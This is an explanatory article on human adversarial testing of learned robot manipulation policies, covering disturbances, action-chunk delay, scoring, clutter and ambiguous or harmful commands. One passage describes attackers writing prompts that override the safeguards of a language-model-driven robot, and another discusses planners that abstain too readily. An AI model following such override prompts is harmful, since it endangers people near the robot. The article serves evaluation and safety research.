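# Human adversarial testing of robot manipulation: people who disturb robots during physical trials

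## What a human adversarial test of a robot is

In a human adversarial test of robot manipulation, a person deliberately interferes with a robot while it handles objects. The person may push an object away as the gripper closes on it, clutter the table, or give the robot a confusing instruction. Researchers use these tests to learn how a robot fails, and how often, when conditions are not arranged in its favour.

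The robots in these tests run on learned programs, whereas a traditional factory arm repeats movements that an engineer specified. Such a program, called a *policy*, turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into movements. It usually learns to do this from recordings of people steering the arm. Developers train a *generalist policy* on many tasks and intend it to follow instructions it was not specifically trained on. A common design is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which developers make by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions. One much-tested example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

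### From camera image to movement

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on physical robots at many sites. It uses the Franka, a seven-jointed arm common in research laboratories, with two external cameras and a third on the wrist. The policy receives the images, the robot's state and a text instruction. For each step of movement, it returns eight numbers: a target position for each of the seven joints and one for the gripper.

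Policies of this kind usually predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, rather than a single step. The policy computes a chunk of H actions from the current observation o and the instruction ℓ. The robot carries out some or all of them, and then the policy predicts a new chunk from a new observation. With H = 50 and 50 actions a second, one chunk covers a second of movement.

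In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe robots that they host for outside teams. A team's policy posts actions to a queue, each with its duration, and the robot executes them in order. Nobody can recall a queued action, so if a cup moves just after the cameras capture an image, the arm keeps reaching for the old spot until a newer prediction takes effect.

The policies that Yakefu and colleagues tested also used only the current images, with no record of earlier ones. On tasks where the same image recurs at different stages, such as going somewhere and coming back, the policies averaged 5% success, against 22% over all thirty tasks. When a tester moves an object, such a policy may have no record of where the object was a second earlier.

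### Rollouts and success

A *rollout* is one attempt by a policy at one task, from the start position to success, failure or timeout. The usual score is the success rate, the share of rollouts that succeed. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call it the dominant metric in robot learning but object that papers often report it with little information about how many runs were done or how success was defined. In an example from their own laboratory, three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the rollout a failure and the third a success.

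Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that 98 stated a success criterion, but no two criteria were the same. Only 70 gave the number of trials behind a reported rate.

Success rates also don't show how much of a task a robot completed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had one policy that finished a pancake-serving task in 4 of 23 rollouts but flipped the pancake in all 23. To measure partial completion, Nguyen and colleagues compute a progress score alongside the success rate. A rollout that satisfies s of a task's K criteria earns s/K, and the progress score is the average over all rollouts.

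### One test from start to finish

The following test is invented, but its disturbances resemble ones researchers have used. A laboratory wants to know how well a policy follows the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" under interference. The team first writes down that, to succeed, the policy must leave the blue cup upright on the shelf, with the gripper clear of it, within 90 seconds. It then runs twenty rollouts in the *nominal condition*, the undisturbed version of the task, and the policy succeeds in eighteen. An *adversarial tester*, a person whose task is to make the policy fail within stated limits, then sits down across the table.

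A robot arm reaches for a cup. When the gripper is ten centimetres away, the tester slides the cup fifteen centimetres to the left. The arm continues towards the old position until it finishes its current chunk of actions. The next images show the cup in its new place, and the policy redirects the arm and grasps the cup by the rim. A weak policy would close the gripper where the cup had been, and might even move the empty gripper to the shelf and open it there.

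The tester now holds the base of the cup for three seconds. The fingers slip off, and the arm rises empty, then goes down again. A policy that works only from the current images may have an advantage here, since an empty gripper above a cup on a table looks much like the start of an ordinary attempt.

Before the robot arrives, the tester puts a green cup where the blue one stood at the start. This is harder for the robot than a cup added at random, because its policy may have learned where objects usually stand as well as what they look like. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports nearly the same test on a physical robot, in which researchers moved the target a short way and put a different object in its old place. In one rollout π0.5 found the moved target, while another policy, LaWAM, missed it. Single rollouts like these illustrate the problem but are too little evidence to rank the two policies.

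The green cup also makes the instruction ambiguous. The written criterion names the blue cup, but the policy never receives the criterion. If the arm shelves the green cup, the scorer must record a failure even though the arm followed a fair reading of the instruction.

Suppose the arm picks up the blue cup and starts moving it towards the shelf. The tester then types a new instruction, "put the green cup on the shelf". The arm should now put the blue cup down somewhere first, a step its training demonstrations may never have included. Instead, it puts the blue cup on the shelf, so the trial counts as a failure under the new instruction.

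The team cannot tell much from this one result. The policy may have ignored the new sentence, or it might have responded if the arm had been empty or the green cup had been somewhere less unusual. Researchers who want to know how much a disturbance affects performance therefore tend to apply one at a time. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 moved a cucumber successfully in 9 of 10 undisturbed rollouts, 7 of 10 with a checkered cloth on the table, and 4 of 10 with a carrot beside the cucumber. The same disturbance can do much more harm on one task than on another. When the task was handing over a flower, the tablecloth alone reduced π0.5's successes from 9 to 2.

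### The parts of a test

Every such test has a *perturbation*, a change that the tester makes to the scene, the object or the instruction before or during a rollout. Its size matters as much as its kind. Sliding a cup two centimetres is a different test from sliding it fifteen, and readers can't tell which was run if a report says only "we moved the object".

The timing of a disturbance affects what it tests. If a cup moves before the gripper closes, the policy has to aim again, and if the cup slips out afterwards, it has to start over. The simulated benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) gives each mid-task disturbance a set duration and a phase of the task that triggers it. In a *scripted protocol*, the team likewise fixes the kind, timing and size of each perturbation in advance. In a *free-form protocol*, the tester chooses the task or the perturbation and reacts to what the robot does.

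Limits on the tester keep the test meaningful, since anyone can make a robot fail by taking away the object it needs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps its tasks solvable. When it blocks the arm's route, it leaves another route free of collisions, and when it forces the first grasp to fail, the robot can still retry. Other limits protect the equipment and the tester's fingers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a similar rule for red teams in computer security, which attack their own organisation under limits that prevent lasting damage.

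Scoring rules written for undisturbed tasks can give misleading results in adversarial tests. Yakefu and colleagues deduct half a point from a ten-point progress score each time the robot retries a step, which makes sense when nobody is interfering. In an adversarial test, a retry is often the recovery the team hopes for, so the same rule would penalise it. Nguyen and colleagues allow an evaluator to end a rollout that risks damage and count it as a failure, but a tester who provokes such a stop has caused part of that failure. Besides the score, a useful record includes each *failure mode*, a distinct way of failing that recurs under similar conditions, such as closing the gripper on air and continuing the task.

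The last part is the number of rollouts in each condition. Ten is common, and Nguyen and colleagues use 25 per task. A comparison between policies also needs *blinding*, which means the tester or the scorer doesn't know which policy is running. Without it, a tester who wants one policy to win can push the cup a little further when the other is running.

### Where "red teaming" comes from

Researchers often call adversarial testing *red teaming*, a phrase from military exercises in which some of an army's own people play the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) attributes the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War exercises,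 and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. Both explanations could be true if the colour was in use before the phrase. The US National Security Agency set up red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s, and after ChatGPT's release in 2022 the term spread to attempts to draw harmful output from language models.

The word "adversarial" fits robot tests imperfectly, because a person who slides a cup away usually stands in for a careless colleague or a curious child, not an enemy. The tests are also narrower than the original practice of red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that red teaming ought to challenge a project's assumptions from its conception, and they criticise AI developers for testing only what they have already built. The cup test has the same limitation, since it looks for ways to break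 a finished policy.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) described red teaming of robots as "still nascent". Its example shows that developers cannot find a policy's weak points by reasoning alone. A pick-and-place policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied object positions succeeded about 65% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when the table was a few centimetres higher or lower. A person standing close by, which might seem the harder condition, made almost no difference. Researchers look for such weak points with human testers and by *automated search*, in which an algorithm proposes scenes, objects or instructions and keeps those on which the policy fails.

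### Evaluation, certification and software attacks

An adversarial tester looks for conditions that make the robot fail and that an ordinary evaluation leaves out. A failure proves that such a condition exists but gives little information about how often a robot at work would meet it. In an ordinary evaluation, the tester tries to keep everything the same across trials. For example, Yakefu and colleagues lay a reference photograph over the live camera view and have the tester move the objects until the two match. The result estimates how often the policy succeeds from those starting positions.

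In a safety certification, assessors check a robot or its installation against a written standard, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, which covers things like emergency stops and safeguards around the arm. Certification concerns the machine more than its skill, so an arm could pass even if it drops every cup it picks up.

A software attack alters what goes into or comes out of the robot's computer. Some disturbances in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are of this type, such as a frozen camera feed or the replay of an old action chunk, which a person at the table cannot produce by hand. Jailbreaking is closer to what a human tester does. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues describe an attacker who writes prompts that override the safeguards of a robot that runs on a language model, to make it do harm. A human tester can also give misleading instructions, but to make the robot fail its task rather than hurt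 someone.

### What generalist policies achieve undisturbed

Failures under disturbance are hard to interpret without the nominal success rate, and in 2026 that rate depends heavily on whether the policy has trained for the task. Between September and October, Nguyen and colleagues tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models that controlled the same robots: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Evaluators at 124 sites made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand. Without task-specific training, no system succeeded in more than 13% of its rollouts in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

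Training on the task changes the results. Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA the same 100 demonstrations per task, then ran 25 rollouts of each. The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages cover five tasks per robot, and the last column shows a single Franka task similar to the invented cup test.

| Policy | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka arm | Bimanual-YAM (two arms) | G1 humanoid | Mug on coaster (Franka) |
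|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 0 | 100 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 0 | 12 |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 0 | 56 |
| G0.5 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 75.2 | 0 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 0 | 48 |

These figures are close to a best case, because the team recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot in the same surroundings, but they still vary widely. A year earlier, Yakefu and colleagues found that π0.5, trained separately for each task, succeeded 90% of the time at putting a cup on a coaster but only about 43% of the time on average over thirty tabletop tasks. A good result on a cup is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will do on the next task.

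The mug column gives results without interference. π0.5 put the mug on the coaster in all 25 rollouts, so if it began to miss when someone slid the mug around, the sliding would be the most likely cause. GR00T N1.7 failed 22 of 25 rollouts, so a tester who disturbed it would see many failures but could attribute almost none of them to the disturbance.

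## Moving objects, interrupting grasps and adding clutter

When a tester slides a cup away from a closing gripper, the robot can miss it for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. A faster computer helps if the robot reacts too late, but not if the cup ends up on its side and the policy's training demonstrations never included a cup in that position.

### Four reasons why interference breaks a policy

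The simplest reason is delay. As in the invented cup test, the arm finishes its current chunk of actions before it can respond to the cup's new position.

The tester's hand can change the robot's predicted movements even if the cup stays where it is. People usually record demonstrations by steering the arm at a table where nobody else is working, so the training images contain few hands or none. The hand can also hide the cup from a camera. A hand reaching across the table changes the image more than the bystander who barely affected the policy of Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues.

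Even when the image is up to date and shows no hand, the scene may be in a state that the demonstrations never covered. The cup may have tipped over, or the gripper may be half closed beside it at an odd angle. A policy trained by imitation has little relevant training data for such a state. If its next movement is slightly wrong, the arm moves into a state even less like the demonstrations, and the errors grow.

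Finally, the tester can undo a step the robot has finished, for example by taking the cup off the shelf after the gripper has let go. A policy without memory may start again if the scene looks like the beginning of the task, or it may withdraw the arm because the arm's position resembles the end of a successful demonstration. A system that keeps a list of finished steps can fail because it has marked the cup as done and never checks the shelf again.

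### How old the robot's information gets

Three numbers determine the delay: the time d that the policy needs to compute a chunk, the number H of actions that the arm executes from it, and the rate f at which the arm executes them. If the policy starts computing a new chunk only when the arm has finished the old one, then at the end of a chunk the arm is acting on an image of age

d + H/f

In an illustrative case, the policy takes 0.2 seconds to compute a chunk of 8 actions, and the arm executes them at 10 per second, which takes 0.8 seconds. By the end of the chunk, the arm is acting on information 1.0 second old. If a hand moves a cup at 0.2 metres per second for 0.5 seconds during that second, the cup shifts 10 centimetres. The Franka's standard gripper opens to 8 centimetres, so its fingers would miss the cup.

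Suppose the hand starts moving just after the camera takes an image. The cup reaches its new place after half a second, but the arm keeps moving towards the old one for another half second, until the camera takes the next image. The policy then needs 0.2 seconds to compute, so the first corrected movement comes 1.2 seconds after the hand began to move and 0.7 seconds after the cup stopped. If the tester finishes the same slide just before the camera takes an image, the arm starts to correct 0.2 seconds after the cup stops. Testers can't see where one chunk ends and the next begins, so the same push may be hard for the robot in one rollout and easy in the next.

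Real delays can be much longer. In *VLA-Corrector*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured 0.23 seconds for one π0.5 prediction and used an arm that executes 10 actions a second, which is close to the example. But their timing calculations for that arm assume chunks of 50 actions, which take five seconds to execute. In that time, a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second could carry a cup one metre.

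Executing fewer actions from each chunk shortens the delay but requires more computation. Pan and colleagues tested this on MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. When the arm executed 10 actions at a time, π0.5 succeeded in 64.5% of rollouts and made about 20 predictions per rollout. With 50 actions at a time, it made about 5 predictions, and success fell to 48.7%. Nobody was interfering in these tasks, so even the robot's own small errors lower its success rate when it cannot correct them until the chunk ends.

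### Telling the hand from the displacement

To find out whether the hand or the movement of the cup caused a failure, the tester needs rollouts in which only one of them occurs. The invented cup test could include these conditions:

| Condition | Hand in the image | Cup moves during the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | no | no |
| Empty gesture | yes | no |
| Hidden pull | no | yes |
| Ordinary slide | yes | yes |
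| New starting place | no | no |

In the empty gesture, the tester reaches in at the same moment and along the same path as in an ordinary slide, covers the cup for just as long, and withdraws without moving it. In the hidden pull, a thin thread or a magnet under the table moves the cup while the tester's hands stay out of view. For the new starting place, the tester starts the trial with the cup where the slide would have left it, which shows whether the policy can grasp it there at all.

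Suppose the policy succeeds in 18 of 20 nominal rollouts, 17 with the empty gesture, 18 from the new starting place, 9 with the hidden pull and 8 with the ordinary slide. The hand's appearance and the cup's new position would then explain very little, and most of the failures would come from moving the cup mid-rollout. The team could next have the arm execute fewer actions per chunk. If success rose, delay would be the likely cause of the failures. If it didn't, the policy would probably be struggling with the position in which the slide had left the arm.

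In *Inner Monologue* (2022), Huang, Xia and colleagues had people deliberately make a robot's actions fail while a language model chose the robot's next action. The system reported the result of each action to the model as text, so the model could order another attempt. This helps when a step needs repeating, but not when a cup moves in the middle of a grasp, because the model intervenes only between actions.

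*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating the causes. Its robot pushed a T-shaped block onto a marked outline. In one test, a person waved a hand in front of the camera without touching the block, and the robot stayed on course. In others, a person moved the block while the robot was adjusting it, or after the robot had finished and was heading to its end position, and the robot went back to correct it. These were single episodes on one task, so they showed that a learned policy can recover from such disturbances but not how often it does.

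### A person who helps or interrupts

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) studied interference on a larger scale in simulation. It has 37 task variants in which an animated person shares the table with the robot, sorted by what the person does. In *cueing* tasks, the person's behaviour, such as offering an object, indicates what the robot should do. In *contribution* tasks, the person does part of the job, such as stacking one of three bowls. In *interruption* tasks, the person picks up an object that the robot is about to grasp, inspects it and puts it back. In *co-presence* tasks, the person does unrelated work nearby.

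The team trained four learned policies on 300 demonstrations per task and ran 100 rollouts of each task. They also tested two hand-programmed controllers, which plan movements from exact object positions instead of images. One of them also receives the person's position and the state of the interaction, such as whether the person has put the object back. Any contact between the robot and the person counts as a failure.

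The table gives average success rates. π0 is a predecessor of π0.5, and ACT is a smaller policy that learns by imitation and predicts action chunks. The other two learned policies did worse than π0 overall.

| Condition | Controller with information about the person | Controller without it | π0 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Contribution | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
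| Interruption | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Co-presence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The controller without information about the person uses no camera images, so a hand's appearance cannot confuse it, and it always has the current position of every object. It succeeded in 97% of rollouts next to a person doing unrelated work, but in only a few rollouts of the interruption tasks. Knowing where an object is isn't enough when somebody is holding it, because the robot also has to wait until the person puts it back.

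The effect of a person's actions also depends on the task. π0 stacked bowls successfully in 93% of rollouts when the person was busy with something else, 32% when the person interrupted, and 2% when the person stacked one of the bowls. But it was better at putting an object in a cabinet when the person helped, succeeding in 44% of rollouts when the person opened the drawer for it and 8% with an uninvolved person nearby. Opening the drawer removes a difficult step, whereas stacking a bowl changes what the robot has to do next.

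To measure the effect of the person more directly, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, using demonstrations without people. It succeeded in 42% of rollouts when nobody was there, 14% with an uninvolved person nearby, 10% when the person contributed and 5% when the person interrupted. The uninvolved person is the closest match to the empty gesture in the cup test, because they never touch the objects the robot needs. But their body can get in the arm's way, and every contact between them counts as a failure, so the fall from 42% to 14% is not purely a visual effect.

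Training on demonstrations that included the person raised the co-presence figure only to 19%, which suggests that the unfamiliar sight of a person was not the whole problem. In the main experiment, 60–66% of the learned policies' failures were failed manipulation or failed recovery, and 22–27% were collisions with the person.

The team then tested one task, moving objects from a table into a bin, on a physical xArm, a commercial robot arm. They again used ACT, trained entirely in simulation, and ran 30 trials in each setting. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials when working alone, 13% when a person did part of the task, and 0% when a person picked up or held one of the objects. Training on simulated demonstrations of the same situations raised success to 33% when a person did part of the task, but it stayed at 0% when a person picked up or held an object.

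The physical result supports the simulation in that both kinds of involvement made a weak policy much worse, but it can't show why. The team ran no physical trials in which a person reached in without touching anything, because the set-up could not measure the distance between person and robot precisely. The person followed the same general script as the animated one, but timing and movement varied from trial to trial. Since the policy failed 60% of the time even when it worked alone, the results give little evidence of how a stronger policy would respond.

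### Targets that people shift during a rollout

Pan and colleagues tested a stronger policy on a physical arm and tried to repair one of the causes, the delay. They added a small network that runs alongside π0.5 and predicts how the camera image should change after each action. More precisely, it predicts the change in the numerical features that π0.5 extracts from the image. At each step, the system compares the predicted change with the observed one:

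E = 1 − cos(predicted change, observed change)

E is close to 0 when the two changes point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The system computes the median of the last 15 scores and raises the alarm only when E stays well above it for five steps in a row, so one odd image does not stop the arm. It then discards the rest of the chunk and has π0.5 generate a new one. While π0.5 computes that chunk, the system steers the movements in the direction that should cancel the deviation.

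For the physical tests, the team trained π0.5 on 10–30 demonstrations per task. They then ran 20 trials per task with and without the added system. In three of the nine tasks, a person moved something by hand once per trial, at a fixed phase of the task and within a range from which the robot could still recover. These are the success rates on the disturbed tasks:

| What the person moved | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the added system |
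|---|---|---|
| The object, as the gripper came close | 45% | 75% |
| The place to put it, after the grasp | 40% | 70% |
| The hole or alignment target, just before insertion | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 40.0% | 68.3% |

Without disturbance, π0.5 alone succeeded in 70.0% of ordinary pick-and-place trials and 56.7% of trials that required precise alignment. The added system raised these rates by 8.3 and 16.6 percentage points, and raised the success rate under disturbance by 28.3 points. The larger gain is consistent with outdated actions causing many of the failures when someone moves the target.

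In simulated tests on MetaWorld, stopping outdated actions alone raised success from 48.7% to 60.4%, and steering the recovery raised it further to 64.4%. This split is approximate, because another experiment in the same paper gives 58.7% for the full system at the same chunk length. When the policy already computed a new chunk at regular intervals while the arm was moving, stopping on an alarm raised success only from 61.3% to 62.4%, while steering brought it to 67.1%. Regular updates and alarms seem to address the same delay. Steering helps afterwards, when the robot has fresh information but is in a bad position.

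The robot still failed nearly a third of the disturbed trials. Some shifts moved the target out of reach, and others came when the gripper was in a pose too awkward for a single correction to save the attempt. The arm had no force sensor, so in tight insertions it sometimes failed because of friction or a small error in height, even after it had corrected its aim. The gripper sometimes hid part of the object, and some objects were hard to distinguish from the background. The steering can only push π0.5 towards movements the policy can already produce, so it can't supply a recovery that the policy never learned.

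The physical tests did not include a control in which a hand appears without moving anything. This would be especially useful because a passing hand also changes the image in ways that the arm's movements do not predict, so the system might discard a good chunk. The robot would lose only a little time if the new chunk were just as good, but the steering would be correcting for an error that the robot had not made.

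### Disturbances in a household

Most of these tests involve a single arm at a table. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, used a two-armed robot on wheels, the AgiBot G1, in simulated copies of a real home. Six of their tasks include a disturbance while the robot is working:

| Task | Disturbance |
|---|---|
| Pick up a product from a shelf | A hand moves it to another place on the same shelf |
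| Pick up a product from a shelf | The light switches between full and quarter strength every two to three seconds |
| Pour coffee beans into a machine | A hand moves the bag before the robot grasps it |
| Pour coffee beans into a machine | A hand pushes the machine while the robot is pouring |
| Pour coffee beans into a machine | A hand moves the bag, then pushes the machine during pouring |
| Press the coffee machine's button | The brightness changes, with light from the side and brief flashes |

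Pushing the machine during pouring is a hard test because the robot is already holding the tilted bag and has to follow the moving opening while the beans are falling. When the person moves both the bag and the machine, the robot has to find the bag again and also adjust to the machine's new position.

The benchmark gives credit for partial progress on a scale from 0 to 100, and Mao and colleagues report one average over all six tasks. Of the eleven learned policies they tested, InternVLA-A1.5, a VLA, had the highest average at 44.2, while π0.5 scored 8.1. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by writing programs through the coding tool Codex, scored 27.1. In the best system, which scored 50.8, Codex wrote programs and called InternVLA-A1.5 for some of the movements.

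These averages mix moved objects with changes in lighting, so they can't show which was harder. They also can't show how much the disturbances lowered performance. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 11.3 on the benchmark's undisturbed manipulation tasks, far below its score under disturbance, but that group contains long chores such as preparing a meal. A fair comparison would need scores on the same six tasks without interference.

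The benchmark also has five tasks that start just after something has gone wrong, with an empty gripper beside the object or a cup on its side. Nothing else moves during the rollout, so these tasks test whether a system can cope with an awkward state when it has time to look. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 23.2 on these tasks and 44.2 under active disturbance, while Claude Code, a coding tool running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 44.2 on these tasks and 17.1 under active disturbance. The two groups use different tasks, and other coding agents did about equally well on both, but the reversal is a reason to test the two abilities separately.

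On a smaller set of tasks, the team ran the same systems on the physical robot, with 30 trials per task. InternVLA-A1.5's disturbance score fell from 42.7 in simulation to 30.0, and Codex's fell from 26.8 to 24.0. The score of OpenWAM-Alpha, another learned policy, rose from 9.2 to 10.5. The three systems ranked in the same order as in simulation, which gives some support to the simulated ranking but less to the scores themselves.

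### Programmed checks on a humanoid

A programmer can tell a robot what to check so that it notices an undone step without having to learn how. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Alex, a humanoid robot that opens doors and sorts balls. An operator assembles Alex's behaviour from actions such as walking, reaching and turning a handle. Most of these actions refer to an object's current position, so the hand aims for where the cameras last found the handle rather than where it would be if every earlier movement had gone perfectly.

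The operator can place checks between these actions. One type of check draws an imaginary sphere or capsule in space, counts the depth camera's points inside it and can also test their average colour. If the robot should be holding a yellow ball, a sphere around its hand should contain many yellow points. If there are too few, the program can branch to another sequence or go back to an earlier step. A check usually takes less than 10 milliseconds. Calvert and colleagues use these checks to detect whether a ball is in the hand, whether a door has opened and whether a person is standing in the doorway. In one demonstration, the robot sorted six balls by colour in 45 seconds while a person interfered.

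Doors are difficult because many have springs that push them closed. If a person pulls the door out of the robot's hand, the robot may be in the right place but no longer holding the door, or the door may already be wide open and need no further pulling. A check on the space where the door should be can distinguish these situations, if the operator thought to include it and wrote a response for each. The main weakness of this approach is that the program handles only the interference its author foresaw, whereas a learned policy may improvise in a case that nobody planned for. Results from Alex therefore show what explicit checks can do, but not how a generalist policy would respond to the same person.

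### Clutter and lighting

Unlike moving the target, adding clutter or changing the lighting usually leaves the robot's old information correct. If a tester dims the lamp, the cup is still where the last image showed it, and a chunk of actions that the policy has already computed still leads to the right place. But the cup may look unfamiliar in the next image. If the light flickers, the policy may also receive a bright image for one chunk and a dark one for the next.

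An added object can block the arm or hide the target from a camera, and an object that resembles the target can draw the gripper to itself. A tablecloth changes only the background and perhaps how easily the target slides. Testers should therefore record whether they changed the surface or added objects, even though both make the scene look busier.

Researchers disagree about how much backgrounds matter. Yakefu and colleagues concluded from a test on altered images that background changes have little effect. Altering images keeps the cup, the arm and the camera exactly the same, so any change in the policy's response must come from the background. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues also edit images to predict which conditions will make a policy fail. But if the arm never acts on the altered images, errors can't build up. A prediction that is a few millimetres off may look harmless on one image,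 but on a real arm the next images would come from slightly wrong positions. Edited images may also leave out the shadows and reflections that a real change of surface would cause.

Pan and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulated rollouts, where errors can build up, using RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Over 2,500 rollouts of each kind, π0.5 succeeded in 68.2% of clean scenes and 62.6% of randomised ones, which vary the clutter, background and lighting, among other things. The drop is modest for several changes at once, and changing the background alone probably lowers success by less, which fits the conclusion of Yakefu and colleagues. But these are averages over 50 tasks, and the policy had trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations. The effect on a particular task may be much larger. On a physical robot, the tablecloth in *Ego Guidance* harmed performance far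 more on the flower task than on the cucumber task.

The RoboTwin results also suggest that clutter and delay are separate problems. When the arm executed 30 actions per chunk instead of 50, success rose to 72.0% in clean scenes and 66.8% in randomised ones. The added monitoring and steering raised it to 76.0% and 70.2%, but the gap between the two kinds of scene stayed at 5 to 6 points. Reacting faster can help a robot catch up with a moving cup without necessarily helping it find a cup among other objects.

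## Tricky, ambiguous and harmful commands

A tester can also make a robot fail through commands alone. In the invented cup test, the tester typed "put the green cup on the shelf" while the arm was carrying the blue one. Unlike a push or a dimmed lamp, a command can change what the robot ought to do. Sometimes the correct response is to ask a question or keep the arm still.

| Command | Example | Correct response | How a success score can mislead |
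|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Pop the blue cup up on the shelf" | Act | One wording may work while others fail |
| Ambiguous reference | "Put the cup on the shelf", with two cups on the table | Ask, or act if either cup will do | A lucky guess counts as a success |
| False premise | "Put the red cup on the shelf", with no red cup | Say that it is missing | Refusing and grabbing the blue cup both score zero |
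| Change of mind | "No, the green one", with the blue cup in the gripper | Put the blue cup down safely, then fetch the green one | The score ignores what happened to the blue cup |
| Contradictory order | "Put the cup on the shelf and leave it on the table" | Ask | Putting the cup on the shelf may count as a success |
| Harmful request | "Knock the cup onto the floor" | Refuse | Success means doing the harm |

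Whether a robot should act on an ambiguous command or ask for clarification depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If the command could refer to either of two identical, empty cups, asking is a nuisance, but if one cup holds somebody's hot coffee, the robot should ask. The team therefore has to write down before the trial which responses it will accept.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight classes of harmless commands that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. They include commands that refer to absent objects, commands that refer to ambiguous objects, requests that depend on the user's taste ("Hand me my favorite drink"), questions that need a sense the robot lacks ("Does the orange smell bad?"), and tasks that need no action, such as turning off a monitor that is already off.

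### Planners and direct policies

How a robot can respond to a bad command depends on how it turns words into movement. In one design, a language model planner receives the command, often with a camera image, and calls skills such as "grasp the cup", which separate programs or policies carry out. Because the planner outputs text, it can also respond with a question.

In the other design, a VLA maps words and images straight to movement, so it can't ask "which cup?". The closest it can come to refusing is to keep sending the arm's current position. Developers can add a way to reply. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 project in which Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting.

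Planners can ask for clarification, but they rarely do. Yeke and colleagues gave six models photographs of indoor scenes with commands from their eight classes, 6,069 in all, and asked for action plans. No robot carried out the plans. Another model classified each answer as going ahead with the task or abstaining, which could mean asking for clarification. Its classifications matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

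Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%. Across all six models, the rate was 41.3% when the command named an absent object but only 2.6% when it could refer to several objects in view. Yeke and colleagues sorted the cases in which GPT 5.4 went ahead. In the largest group, 964 answers, the plan picked one plausible target without asking. In another 430, the model invented a target. Letting GPT 5.4 models reason more made them abstain less often.

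When the planner's standing instructions presented abstaining as a valid choice, Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on 1,000 commands. But every command in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%. The result doesn't show whether the planner would still carry out ordinary commands, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

*VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that navigate through buildings by following instructions, some of which name objects that aren't there. Simply adding a "not found" answer to the robot's options could make it give up before it had searched properly. A test of refusal therefore needs to mix valid commands with bad ones and score each kind separately.

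### Why a VLA may ignore the words

Imitation training teaches a policy to predict the action *a* that a demonstrator would take, given the camera view *v* and the instruction ℓ. If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the words add nothing that the image doesn't already contain:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

A policy can match the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction if each kind of scene always came with the same command in training. For example, if the command was always "put the cup on the shelf" when a cup and a shelf were present, the policy may do that whatever the tester types.

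*LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images without the instructions. It succeeded in an average of 44.6% of rollouts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. Because the difference was only about three percentage points, success rates on this benchmark reveal little about whether a policy follows instructions.

Much of the other evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA fine-tuned for speed and accuracy, did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one on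 a group of tasks with different objects. Blank instructions substantially reduced its performance only on long tasks.

Asking for a different task in a familiar scene is a harder test. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in only 0.4% of rollouts. The paper also proposes a partial remedy that compares the policy's actions with those of a model that sees only the images, then amplifies the difference the instruction makes. With this remedy, π0.5 less often carried out the task it had trained on instead of the one requested, but it still succeeded in only 10.3% of rollouts on the tasks least like its training data.

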